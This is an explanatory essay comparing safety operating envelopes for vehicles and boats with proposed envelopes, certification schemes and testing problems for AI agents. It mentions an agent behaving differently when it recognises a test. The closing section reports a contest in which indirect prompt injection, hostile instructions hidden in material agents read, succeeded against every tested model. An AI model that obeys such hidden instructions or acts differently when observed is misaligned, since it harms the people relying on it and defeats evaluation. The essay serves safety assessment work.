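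The safe state can itself be dangerous, since a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle. IMO asks shipowners to assess the risk of each fallback state, and to have more than one independent state available if the assessment shows this is needed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an amendment to the new driving rules on how manufacturers describe the response to failures. That response may be fallback operation, backup systems or the removal of automated functions.

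Some departures from the specified operating conditions are permanent. If a factory changes its lighting or a city rebuilds its junctions, stopping and waiting will not restore the old conditions. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider such drift feasible to detect but harder to respond to, because retraining the model can mean revising the ODD and repeating the validation, which is slow and expensive. This gives an operator under commercial pressure a reason to describe the drift as minor.

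### Comparing one envelope with another

In all these industries, the maker sets the operating limits, subject to approval where the law requires it. ISO 34503 standardises the headings of an ODD but lets its writer choose the level of detail. Two makers can therefore satisfy the same authority with documents that a buyer cannot compare directly.

A well-informed buyer can partly get around this. In ISO's example, a city council can write an ODD into its procurement specification and ask each bidder to show that its vehicles cover the conditions listed. The resulting yes or no applies only to that council's streets, so the next council has to start again. The approach also works only if the bidders measure the same things. If one bidder states a maximum rainfall in centimetres per hour and another excludes "adverse weather", the council still has to ask the second what it means.

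The Recreational Craft Directive sorts boats into four public categories, with the same limits for every builder. This makes boats easy to compare but describes each one less precisely. A builder whose hull can handle 3 m seas must either accept category C, which has a 2 m limit, or strengthen the boat until it qualifies for category B. The maker of an automated shuttle, by contrast, can declare whatever rainfall limit its tests support. Limits set this way fit the product more closely, but buyers have no shared categories for comparing the shuttle with its rivals.

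## Proposed operating envelopes for general-purpose models and agents

The designers of a shuttle bus or a weld-inspection system know roughly where it will work, but a company that sells a general-purpose language model may not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to sort hospital patients by urgency. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that nobody can assess the risk of such a model until someone states its operating envelope, because every use brings its own risks and there are too many uses to examine. She drew a comparison with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She therefore wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

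Khlaaf also warned against calling a system safe just because it does what its developers intended. A system can meet its specification and still harm people, so a stated purpose is only a starting point for the assessment.

### From driving to AI in general

Khlaaf took the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving but replaced roads and weather with five headings:

| Heading | What the assessor considers | Examples |
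|---|---|---|
| Application | the field of use | human health, law, finance |
| Users | people who run or supervise the system, supply its data or feel its effects | end user, data labeller, human reviewer |
| Vector | the part of the system through which harm could arise | training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | groups whom the system might treat worse | race, age, disability |
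| Assets | what the organisation could lose or expose | data, money, computing power |

One of Khlaaf's worked entries concerns a classifier that detects skin cancer. The hazard is training data that represent some groups poorly, and the trigger is a patient who is not white. The assessor enters human health as the application, the end user as the person involved, training data as the vector, race as the characteristic and data as the asset. The likely effect is that the classifier misses a cancer or calls it benign. Khlaaf gives this hazard a risk index of 2B, where 2 means "critical", the second of four levels of severity, and B means "probable", the second of five levels of frequency. Developers then reduce the risk, for instance by collecting more images, and rate the hazard again.

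The severity follows from a written definition, but the frequency is only an illustration. Khlaaf's paper does not cover how to estimate likelihood, which she noted is an open problem for AI because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Her headings work as a checklist for finding hazards. The entries under them have no units, limits or order of severity. Even for a single application, the main entries under the other four headings give more than 6,000 combinations.

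Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024), in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, tried to attach numbers. The three engineers, one of them at the University of Warwick, describe an AI system by its ODD and by its "behaviour competencies", meaning things it can measurably do, such as changing lanes. They treat residual risk, which remains after all safety measures, as a gap between two sets of conditions:

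deployment risk = T − D
current risk = C(t) − D

D is the design domain, T is the target domain and C(t) is the current domain at time t, as in the ISO standard for vehicles. The ratio for competencies is the target domain divided by the part of it that the competencies cover. If a town's streets require 20 kinds of manoeuvre and a shuttle bus can perform 16 of them, the ratio is 20/16, or 1.25. The ratio rises if the shuttle can perform fewer of them.

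The subtraction usefully identifies conditions that nobody has covered, but it doesn't measure risk. A shuttle that can't handle ten kinds of light rain has a larger gap than one that can't handle a child running into the road, even though the second failure could do more harm. An engineer would have to weight each uncovered condition by how often it occurs and how much harm it could do, and the formulas have no term for either.

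Stettinger and colleagues also expected a system's ODD and competencies to determine its risk level under the EU AI Act. They wrote before the Act was finished, and the final text sorts systems largely by intended purpose. Their proposed certificates are closer to the boat rules. Each certificate would carry labels for the conditions and competencies it covers, and the maker would have to renew it whenever a condition or competency was added or removed. For users, they suggest simple standard symbols instead of long texts.

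### What goes into an agent's envelope

An agent can do harm by acting as well as by giving wrong answers, and three proposals from 2026 make permitted actions part of the envelope. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "agent operational envelope" with five elements:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

| Element | Content | Example: a compliance agent at a financial firm |
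|---|---|---|
| Π, permissions | actions the agent may take | flag suspicious activity, file reports, escalate; not approve loans or trade |
| Σ, domain scope | subjects it may reason about | money laundering, identity checks, sanctions |
| Φ, safety properties | rules that must hold in every run | never tell customers that the firm has reported them |
| Γ, governance constraints | laws and official guidance | US rules against money laundering |
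| Λ, autonomy level | L0 (suggests only) to L3 (acts alone and reports afterwards) | L2: acts within its bounds and escalates when unsure |

The first four elements come from an ontology (here, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and performance measures). The autonomy level comes from the agent's settings.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a "reliability profile" for each agent that a financial institution puts to work. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and several of his co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. A profile covers the whole deployment, including the model, its tools and its credentials, because the same product is far riskier with live credentials than in a sealed test environment. It has four axes:

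- **Autonomy:** five tiers, from T0 (suggests only) to T4 (acts without approval at the time, and must reach a safe state by itself if it cannot continue).
- **Operational design domain:** an open list, so far with 52 candidate uses such as mortgage origination and trade surveillance. Each entry also needs details such as the customers, the data and the jurisdiction.
- **Action class:** a permitted set and a prohibited set, chosen from 12 classes that run from reading data to creating further agents.
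- **Control envelope:** a selection from 55 controls, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs.

One example is an agent that works through alerts about possible money laundering. It runs at T2, where a person approves every material action. It may read and analyse case data, draft an account of the case and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case, freeze a customer's account or contact the customer. Its domain covers retail customers and two patterns of suspicious behaviour, and excludes subjects such as terrorist financing and sanctions evasion.

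*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the ODD as a certified subset of all the states of the surrounding world that the agent might meet. Each state has five dimensions: physical (layout and obstacles), perceptual (sensors and visibility), contextual (time of day and crowding), governance (who has authorised what) and social (privacy and restricted roles).

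One example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit three residents and bring water if they need it. One room is off limits because of a clinical procedure. The corridor to another room is dim, but it is still within the domain as long as the robot keeps below a speed limit. The envelope covers both conditions, although only the dim corridor relates to what the robot is able to do.

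The proposals differ on how to set the envelope for a team of agents. Tuan and Sanyal suggest, as one direction for later work, taking the intersection of the members' envelopes. Hsu and colleagues combine the members' domains and add any action the team can perform together. Suppose one agent reads account data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it. The intersection of their permissions is empty, but together they can move money. Hsu and colleagues' method is safer because it includes that action.

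### Tests before release and guarantees during use

Tuan and Sanyal would test the agent before deployment. For each regulation, software writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. The software also adds cases just above and below any numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 that triggers a report under US rules. A language model marks the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95 per cent of the tests is approved, one that passes 80 to 95 per cent needs a human decision, and one that scores lower is blocked. A digital signature ties the certificate to one version of the code, the model and the ontology, so changing any of these cancels the certificate.

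The pass mark is a poor fit for the safety properties, which are supposed to hold in every run. An agent that fails one of 30 scenarios, the number used in the pilot, still scores 96.7 per cent, even if its failure was telling a suspect about the report.

The pilot examined how well the method generates tests, and did not establish whether certified agents are safer. It produced 1,800 scenarios for fintech, banking, insurance and healthcare in the United States and Vietnam. Suites based on the ontology covered 48.3 per cent of 125 legal requirements, against 33.1 per cent for suites built around imagined types of user. Suites from a model told only the agent's role and industry covered 41 per cent, and the ontology's lead over them was not statistically significant. The ontology also did not help to find more of the faults that the researchers had planted. A certificate would require coverage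 of 95 per cent, and no agent in the pilot scored high enough for approval. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

Hsu and colleagues offer three levels of assurance. At Level 1, a named owner signs a profile compiled from the institution's documents and settings. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs those tests. The level can differ across the four axes, and the headline level is the lowest of them. Some conditions are pass-or-fail "floors", such as no invented facts in a case report, so a good average cannot make up for breaking one. In their two examples, the profile lasts a month, or until someone materially changes the model, tools or controls.

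The proposed check on autonomy is particularly good. An agent counts as T2 only if its logs contain evidence that people genuinely review what it proposes. Assessors look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They can also insert wrong proposals, which are blocked from taking effect, to see who notices. If the reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent is T3 regardless of its settings. The whole scheme is still untried, and its first planned phase would test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words.

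Bensalem and colleagues spread the checking over three layers, because the necessary information arrives at different times. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot observes anything. The operational layer compares sensor readings with the certified domain. The functional layer then controls the movement itself, for example by limiting the force of the arm or stopping when a resident steps into the corridor. If a layer's assumption holds, its guarantee holds with some probability, and that guarantee is the assumption of the next layer. This gives two formulas for the safety of the whole system:

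P(safe) ≥ p(U) + p(O) + p(F) − 2
P(safe) = p(U) × p(O given U) × p(F given U and O)

Here p(U), p(O) and p(F) are the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. If each holds in 98 per cent of runs, the robot is safe in at least 94 per cent of runs, and in 98 per cent if the guarantees always fail together.

The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has the numbers it requires. Bensalem and colleagues' position paper uses illustrative figures and reports no experiment. They acknowledge that standard statistics do not fit, since each step of an agent's run depends on earlier ones and several layers may use the same language model. A new model would also need new estimates. The functional layer makes obvious sense for a robot arm, but it is less clear what it would measure for an agent that only handles documents.

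### Which parts have an order

The proposals rank autonomy most clearly. Tuan and Sanyal want more scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level, although they give only one set of marks. Hsu and colleagues caution that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human supervisor has stopped paying attention.

Hsu and colleagues also grade actions by how hard they are to undo and how much they matter. Reading data is A1, writing internal notes is A5 and moving funds is A9. The order is rough in places. Blocking a card is A8 even though the bank can partly reverse it, while contacting a customer, which they call hard to reverse, is A7.

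The domains themselves are not ranked. The list of 52 financial uses does not place mortgage origination above or below trade surveillance. Bensalem and colleagues treat a state of the world as either inside or outside the certified domain, although the robot may have less freedom in some states than in others.

None of the three proposals specifies how much outside checking an agent needs. Hsu and colleagues leave that decision to the institution, or to a regulator or standards body that chooses to require checking. A boatbuilder, by contrast, can look up how much checking a boat needs using its design category and hull length.

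### Permitted actions and withstood conditions

Most entries in the agent envelopes limit what an agent may do, much as a harbour master can forbid a boat to leave port without changing the hull's strength. The boat's owner can't make the hull withstand rougher water by changing a setting, but an operator can withdraw an agent's access to payments in a minute, or decide that it will handle only mortgage applications.

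| Proposal | Permissions and purposes | Conditions the system must withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | application, user roles | differences between people, such as skin tone, with no stated limits |
| Stettinger and colleagues | restrictions on use | surroundings such as weather, roads and traffic |
| Tuan and Sanyal | actions, subjects, laws, autonomy | none in the envelope, though the tests include hostile inputs |
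| Bensalem and colleagues | authorised rooms, privacy rules, permitted tools | light, obstacles, crowding |
| Hsu and colleagues | autonomy, uses, action classes | customers and data, named but without limits |

There is a good case for this change because permissions limit damage without requiring anyone to predict what the agent will do. An agent without payment credentials cannot send a payment, whatever it has just read. Permissions are also easy to audit. If a bank's policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's credentials allow it to write, a Level 1 profile should already expose the conflict. Text has no obvious equivalent of wind force, so a regulator who insisted on measured conditions might wait years for any envelope. Even the boat rules leave some choice to the operator, since the same hull can qualify for a higher category with a lighter load.

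The argument against defining an envelope by permitted actions is that an agent can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent checked new customers against sanctions lists. It processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations list because a faulty conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Since checking names was the agent's job, a list of permitted actions would not have revealed the fault, but a requirement to match accented names at a stated error rate would have.

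A purpose is a poor substitute for such a requirement because it can cover very different conditions, just as "inshore" covered very different seas. "Retail alerts" includes both tidy records in one language and records with misspelt names and missing dates. Hsu and colleagues partly recognise this. Their test plan includes network failures, conflicting instructions, outdated data and hostile instructions hidden in documents, but the bounded claim sets no limits for these conditions. A bank that relies on another firm's profile could learn that the agent passed without learning how old the data can be before the agent starts to make mistakes.

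Evidence of this kind is scarce even where conditions are easy to measure. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Sabir, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 transport systems built around large AI models. Fourteen reached the highest of four capability grades, meaning they could use the results of one decision to change a later one, but 13 of those had been tested only in simulation or other virtual trials. Of all 42, only one had reached a controlled real-world test, none was in sustained routine use, and none came with substantive evidence on robustness and failure. The record for office agents is unlikely to be better, because their operating conditions are harder to measure than rain, light and traffic.

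In Khlaaf's risk index, removing an agent's power to make payments might turn a 2B hazard into a 4B one, because the same mistake would do less harm. Turning the B ("probable") into a D ("remote") usually requires showing that the agent rarely makes the mistake in the conditions it will meet. Permissions therefore belong in an agent's envelope, but they cannot replace tested conditions. The profile of the agent that screens for money laundering could state, next to its ban on closing cases, how many suspicious transfers it misses when names are spelled in unfamiliar ways or the records are a day old.

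## Why difficulty does not run on one scale for a learned system

A yacht that passes the tests for category B is also fit for category C, without further tests in smaller waves. This works because sea conditions have an order, two variables describe most of what matters, and known physics links the tests to untested conditions. All three points are doubtful for learned systems, although they come closer to holding for narrow tasks than for broad ones. The boat rules also assume that the sea does not react to the boat, which raises separate problems for AI systems.

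### Damaged photographs

Image classifiers were an early test of a severity scale, because software can damage a photograph by a chosen amount. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They damaged each photograph in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and low contrast, at five strengths each. ResNet-50, a widely used network, mislabelled about 24 per cent of the clean photographs and about 61 per cent of the damaged ones.

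Within one kind of damage, the strength levels work much like the Beaufort scale, and errors generally rise with each step, but the levels aren't comparable across kinds. At the top strength, a typical ResNet-50 still labels about 60 per cent of images correctly after a change in brightness, but fewer than 10 per cent after a loss of contrast. A regulator could try to rank the kinds of damage by error rate instead, but training changes the ranking. Yin and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that training on noisy images helped networks cope with noise and blur but made them worse in fog and at low contrast. Preparing a hull for an ocean gale, by contrast, does not make it more likely to capsize on a canal.

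Two conditions that look alike to a person can differ greatly for a network. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels). They then tested it on uniform noise, which makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker at random. The network did no better than guessing, although networks trained on uniform noise outperformed people.

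Adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause an error, also show that the size of a change does not reliably predict its effect. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see. The network classified the original as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

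Their explanation starts with a simple unit that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that there are n inputs, that all the weights have size m, and that each input changes by ε:

typical shift from random changes = ε × m × √n
shift from changes that all push the same way = ε × m × n

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the coordinated change has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real networks are more complicated, but many behave similarly enough for the argument to apply. A classifier can therefore pass a test on visibly grainy photographs and still misclassify a photograph that looks clean. Ordinary weather is unlikely to produce such a precise pattern, but an attacker can search for one.

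Later networks did much better on many of the old tests. *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared networks with people on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images, and the best networks beat people on most of them. But people and networks still tended to make mistakes on different images. A skipper can judge roughly how hard the sea will be on the boat by looking at it, but a person looking at a photograph is much worse at judging how hard it will be for a network.

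### Hard problems and easy variants

*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) later tested the same inference on language models, using pairs of questions in which the harder one added steps or demands to the easier one. Its consistency score measures how often a model that solves the harder question also solves the easier one. GPT-4 scored highest, at 92.2 per cent, so it failed about one in 13 of the easy questions whose harder versions it had solved, sometimes because of irrelevant details. More capable models were usually, but not always, more consistent.

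However, this score needs to be compared with GPT-4's success rate on all the easy questions. If that rate were also 92 per cent, success on the harder version would give a tester no information about the easier one.

In some cases, a model even does better on harder questions. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the following results for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

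| Language of the question | Correct, low difficulty | Correct, medium difficulty | Reasoning in that language, low to medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 97.9% to 1.6% |
| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 89.9% to 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% | 41.9% | fell sharply |

The likely reason is that on harder questions the model stopped reasoning in Swahili, for instance (see the last column), and probably switched to a language it handled better. A tester who saw only the medium questions would expect at least 36 per cent on the easy ones and be wrong by a factor of eight.

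Scores can also rise with difficulty because of how answers are marked. In *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), four models averaged 53.2 points on easy tasks, 59.0 on medium ones and 61.0 on hard ones. The paper attributes this to a scoring method that rewarded long, structured answers, which harder tasks tend to produce.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The paper also reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain complexity, but this well-known result is in dispute. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of the evidence on uneven abilities, notes that a critic contested it on methodological grounds, partly because some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. That complaint doesn't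 apply to the 11-move puzzle, which is solvable.

The number of moves is therefore a poor scale for comparing different types of puzzle, but a measure of complexity can work very well within one type. *XLGoBench* (2026) generated 50 questions per language at each level of complexity for several types of puzzle. For every model and type, a fitted curve of accuracy against complexity explained more than 97 per cent of the variation. A developer of a narrow tool could use such a curve much as a boatbuilder uses a wave limit. Accuracy can fall faster in some languages than in others, so the developer would need a curve for each language the tool accepts.

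Which tasks are hard also depends on the model, whereas four-metre waves are harder than two-metre waves for almost any boat. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran seven coding models five times each on about 100 software engineering tasks. The scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42, so one model's scores account for about 18 per cent of the variation in the other's. On 14 tasks the two differed by 40 points or more, with Claude ahead on eight and Astra on six. Some tasks were hard for all seven models, which scored between 2.3 and 2.7 per cent on the hardest. But a regulator who used one leader's results to sort the tasks into four levels would put many of them in the wrong level for the other.

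People's own sense of difficulty is not a safe substitute, because models can fail at tasks people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) gave six models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. GPT-5.5 solved nine puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved three, and the models' successes overlapped only weakly. Their successors may do better, but Fable 5 was already strong at reasoning and coding when it took the test.

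The same contrast appeared in ordinary use in November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often struggled to work out what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but for an agent with access to a bank account, misunderstanding a simple request may be more dangerous than failing at a hard problem.

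An AI system's pass in a demanding tier therefore cannot replace tests in the easier ones. A boat that passes the tests for a demanding category also qualifies for the easier ones, so a maker of AI systems would have to do more testing than a boatbuilder to claim the same number of tiers.

### Counting the conditions

Wind and waves at four levels each could make 16 combinations, but the boat rules need only four classes because the two generally rise together. The conditions an AI agent meets are more numerous and don't rise together in this way. Here are ten for an agent that processes invoices:

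| Condition | Unit |
|---|---|
| length of the document | pages or tokens |
| number of steps in the job | steps |
| age of the supplier records | days |
| failures of the tools it uses | percentage of calls |
| sharpness of the scan | dots per inch |
| language | none, only names |
| document layout | none, only names |
| ambiguity of the instructions | none |
| unfamiliarity of the case | none |
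| dishonesty of the sender | none |

Ten conditions with four levels each give 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes about 300 runs without a failure. Doing that for every combination would take about 315 million runs and cost about $31 million at ten cents a run. The developer would have to start again after a major update.

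Software testers have a partial answer to this. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined failures in several kinds of software and found that most depended on only one or two conditions, and none on more than six. If that holds, testers only need a test set in which every small group of conditions occurs together at least once. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and with four levels each there are 720 pairs of levels to cover. Each test covers 45 of these, so at least 16 tests are needed, and ordinary software can find a set of about 30. At 300 runs each, that is 9,000 runs, or $900 at the same price. Covering every group of three takes perhaps one or two hundred tests.

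This method is good at finding faults, and developers have little reason to skip it, but it is weaker evidence that a learned system will work across a whole tier. A conventional program usually treats two invoices with the same settings in the same way, while a learned system may handle one correctly and fail on the other because of a phrase that no listed condition describes. Covering combinations evenly also gives rare and common ones the same weight, which Wiesbrock's probabilities are meant to correct.

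The method also assumes that each condition has levels, but the levels in the last five rows of the table have no natural order. A tester can list languages and layouts, then test each one. A tester could measure an instruction's ambiguity by showing it to ten people and counting how many read it the same way, but doing that for every email that reaches the agent would be impractical.

Unfamiliarity is the most awkward source of difficulty because it depends on what the model saw in training. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on esoteric programming languages, which hobbyists mostly design as jokes or puzzles and which rarely appear in training data. The paper argues that difficulty alone doesn't explain the low scores, because AI systems had already solved Olympiad problems and some open problems in mathematics without their accuracy falling to single digits. Models also stay accurate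 when the same problem is set in Rust, a less common but mainstream language, instead of Python. A regulator could therefore rate two programming jobs as equally hard and find that a model does one reliably and almost always fails the other. A buyer who can't see the training data has no direct way to know in advance which job the model will fail.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A naval architect can heel a yacht to a small angle in harbour and use the measurements to calculate how it will behave at large angles. Developers who test a learned system often can't make a similar calculation because they don't know which rule it has learned.

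One reason is shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a pattern that works in its training data but has no lasting connection to the task. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent from the other. Networks could identify the hospital system almost perfectly from the image and use that information as a clue to the diagnosis.

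On new images from the same two hospital systems, the network scored 0.931 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital system alone, without looking for disease, would have scored 0.861. The network's score fell to 0.815 at a third hospital system, where this clue was useless. A test on images from the first two systems could not have exposed the shortcut, because the shortcut raises the score on those images.

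Removing one shortcut does not settle which rule a network will learn. Underspecification means that training can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave differently in new conditions. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), who named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, introduced it with a model of an epidemic. In such a model, with a rate of spread β and a rate of recovery γ, the early growth rate and the peak share of people infected at once are

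growth = β − γ
peak = 1 − (1 + ln R) / R, where R = β / γ

Suppose early case counts grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. A spread rate of 0.3 and a recovery rate of 0.1 fit these counts, but so do rates of 0.7 and 0.5. The first pair gives a peak of 30 per cent of the population infected, and the second gives only 4.5 per cent. Fitting the early counts more carefully can't determine which pair is right, because both fit equally well.

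D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting values. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and more than 2 points on heavily pixelated ones. Copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease also diverged more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. The researchers then checked whether the copies could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. Yachts from the same mould leave the factory nearly identical,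 but a certifier who tested one copy of BERT and approved the rest because of their similar scores would have made a serious mistake.

Some changes of conditions have more predictable effects. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image classifiers and found that those with higher ordinary test scores usually also did better on new data, and the relationship was often close to a straight line. The pattern was weaker for some kinds of artificial image damage and for tissue samples from different hospitals. A developer who has measured the line for a particular change could use it to predict performance under that change only.

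*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) suggests that a network with nearly perfect average performance can still be far wrong on some inputs. It studied small networks on a task where the intermediate quantity they needed was known. On naturally occurring data, the networks' predictions differed from the correct probabilities by less than 0.0003 bits on average, over thirty times better than the study's pass mark. On specially constructed inputs, a network could be wrong about the probability of an outcome by as much as 25 or 26 percentage points. The networks had learned only an approximate version of the intermediate quantity, which explained part of the failures. Nobody has a full list of the intermediate quantities to check in a large language model.

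*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains mathematically why better models can remain uneven. It treats tasks as positions on a line, with scattered points where the model has the right answer. Uncertainty grows in the gaps between these points. If the points lie at random, a randomly chosen task falls on average in a gap twice as long as the average gap, because long gaps take up more of the line. More training adds points and shortens the gaps, but some remain much longer than others.

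The model treats reasoning before an answer as an extra piece of imperfect evidence. By the usual rule for combining two independent estimates, the remaining uncertainty is

v = s × r / (s + r)

where s is the variance without reasoning and r is the variance of the reasoning itself. With r at 1, a task with an s of 16 drops to 0.94, and one with an s of 1 drops to 0.5. Reasoning has reduced a sixteenfold difference to less than twofold, which fits the greater reliability of newer models on many old tests. But the formula cannot tell a tester where the long gaps are, and real tasks don't lie on a line.

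### One model, two scores

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, show how much a score can depend on the test setup, which is separate from both the task and the model. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 1 per cent (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

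The scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so a score of 70.3 per cent does not mean that the model failed three games in ten. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

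The choice of setup also changes how models compare:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives all of these figures except Claude's 97.7 per cent, which comes from an ARC Prize results table. That table doesn't name the setup, but its other figures match those for the adapted setup. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* puts Claude's standard score at 79 per cent, which would still be the highest of the three. Claude and Gemini have almost the same score in one column but differ by more than 30 points in the other.

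OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest records once the history grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got 95.35 per cent from Sol on the same games without altering the model. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them before planning. They also reran low-scoring games with more reasoning and kept the better result, which will have helped but hardly explains a rise of 82 points.

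*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model running on one graphics card. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than a single trick, including files in which the agent records confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the setup. On the standard setup, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort and 38.6 per cent at medium. On the adapted setup, it scored over 98 per cent at both, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports 96.7 per cent even with effort set to none. A tester who varied effort on only one setup would badly misjudge how much it matters on the other.

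ARC Prize told The Decoder, a technology news site, that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. This is a reasonable defence of its standard setup, and a buyer choosing between models may well want such comparisons. A certifier, however, needs evidence from the particular combination of memory, tools and level of effort that customers will use. The reliability profiles for financial agents already do this by covering the whole deployment. If a provider earned a tier for GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapted setup, a customer running the same model through software that discards its reasoning could not rely on that tier.

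## Why a learned system, its conditions and its tests affect each other

An AI agent's operating conditions depend partly on the agent, whereas the sea does not react to a boat. Some of the people who supply the agent's inputs want it to fail, and its own actions change the conditions it meets next. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and its developer can change it soon after it passes.

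### People who want the system to fail

Suppose an agent that pays invoices always mishandles one odd arrangement of bank details, which occurs by chance in one invoice in 100,000. If the agent handles 100,000 invoices a month, ordinary suppliers cause about one wrong payment a month. A fraudster who discovers the arrangement can send 50 such invoices in a morning and collect on all of them. The tester's average error rate was correct for ordinary invoices, but it doesn't apply when someone chooses invoices to trigger the error.

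Let P(x) be how often input x occurs in ordinary use, and f(x) the chance that the system fails on it:

average failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x)
worst case under attack = the highest f(x) among inputs the attacker can find and send

The second line doesn't contain P, so an input too rare to affect the average can still determine the result under attack. Boatbuilders can rely on wave statistics because no attacker chooses the waves to exploit a boat's weak points.

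Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave. In one, reported in Gray Swan's *Latest News* in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on agents built on 13 leading models. They hid hostile instructions in material the agents read, a technique called indirect prompt injection, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

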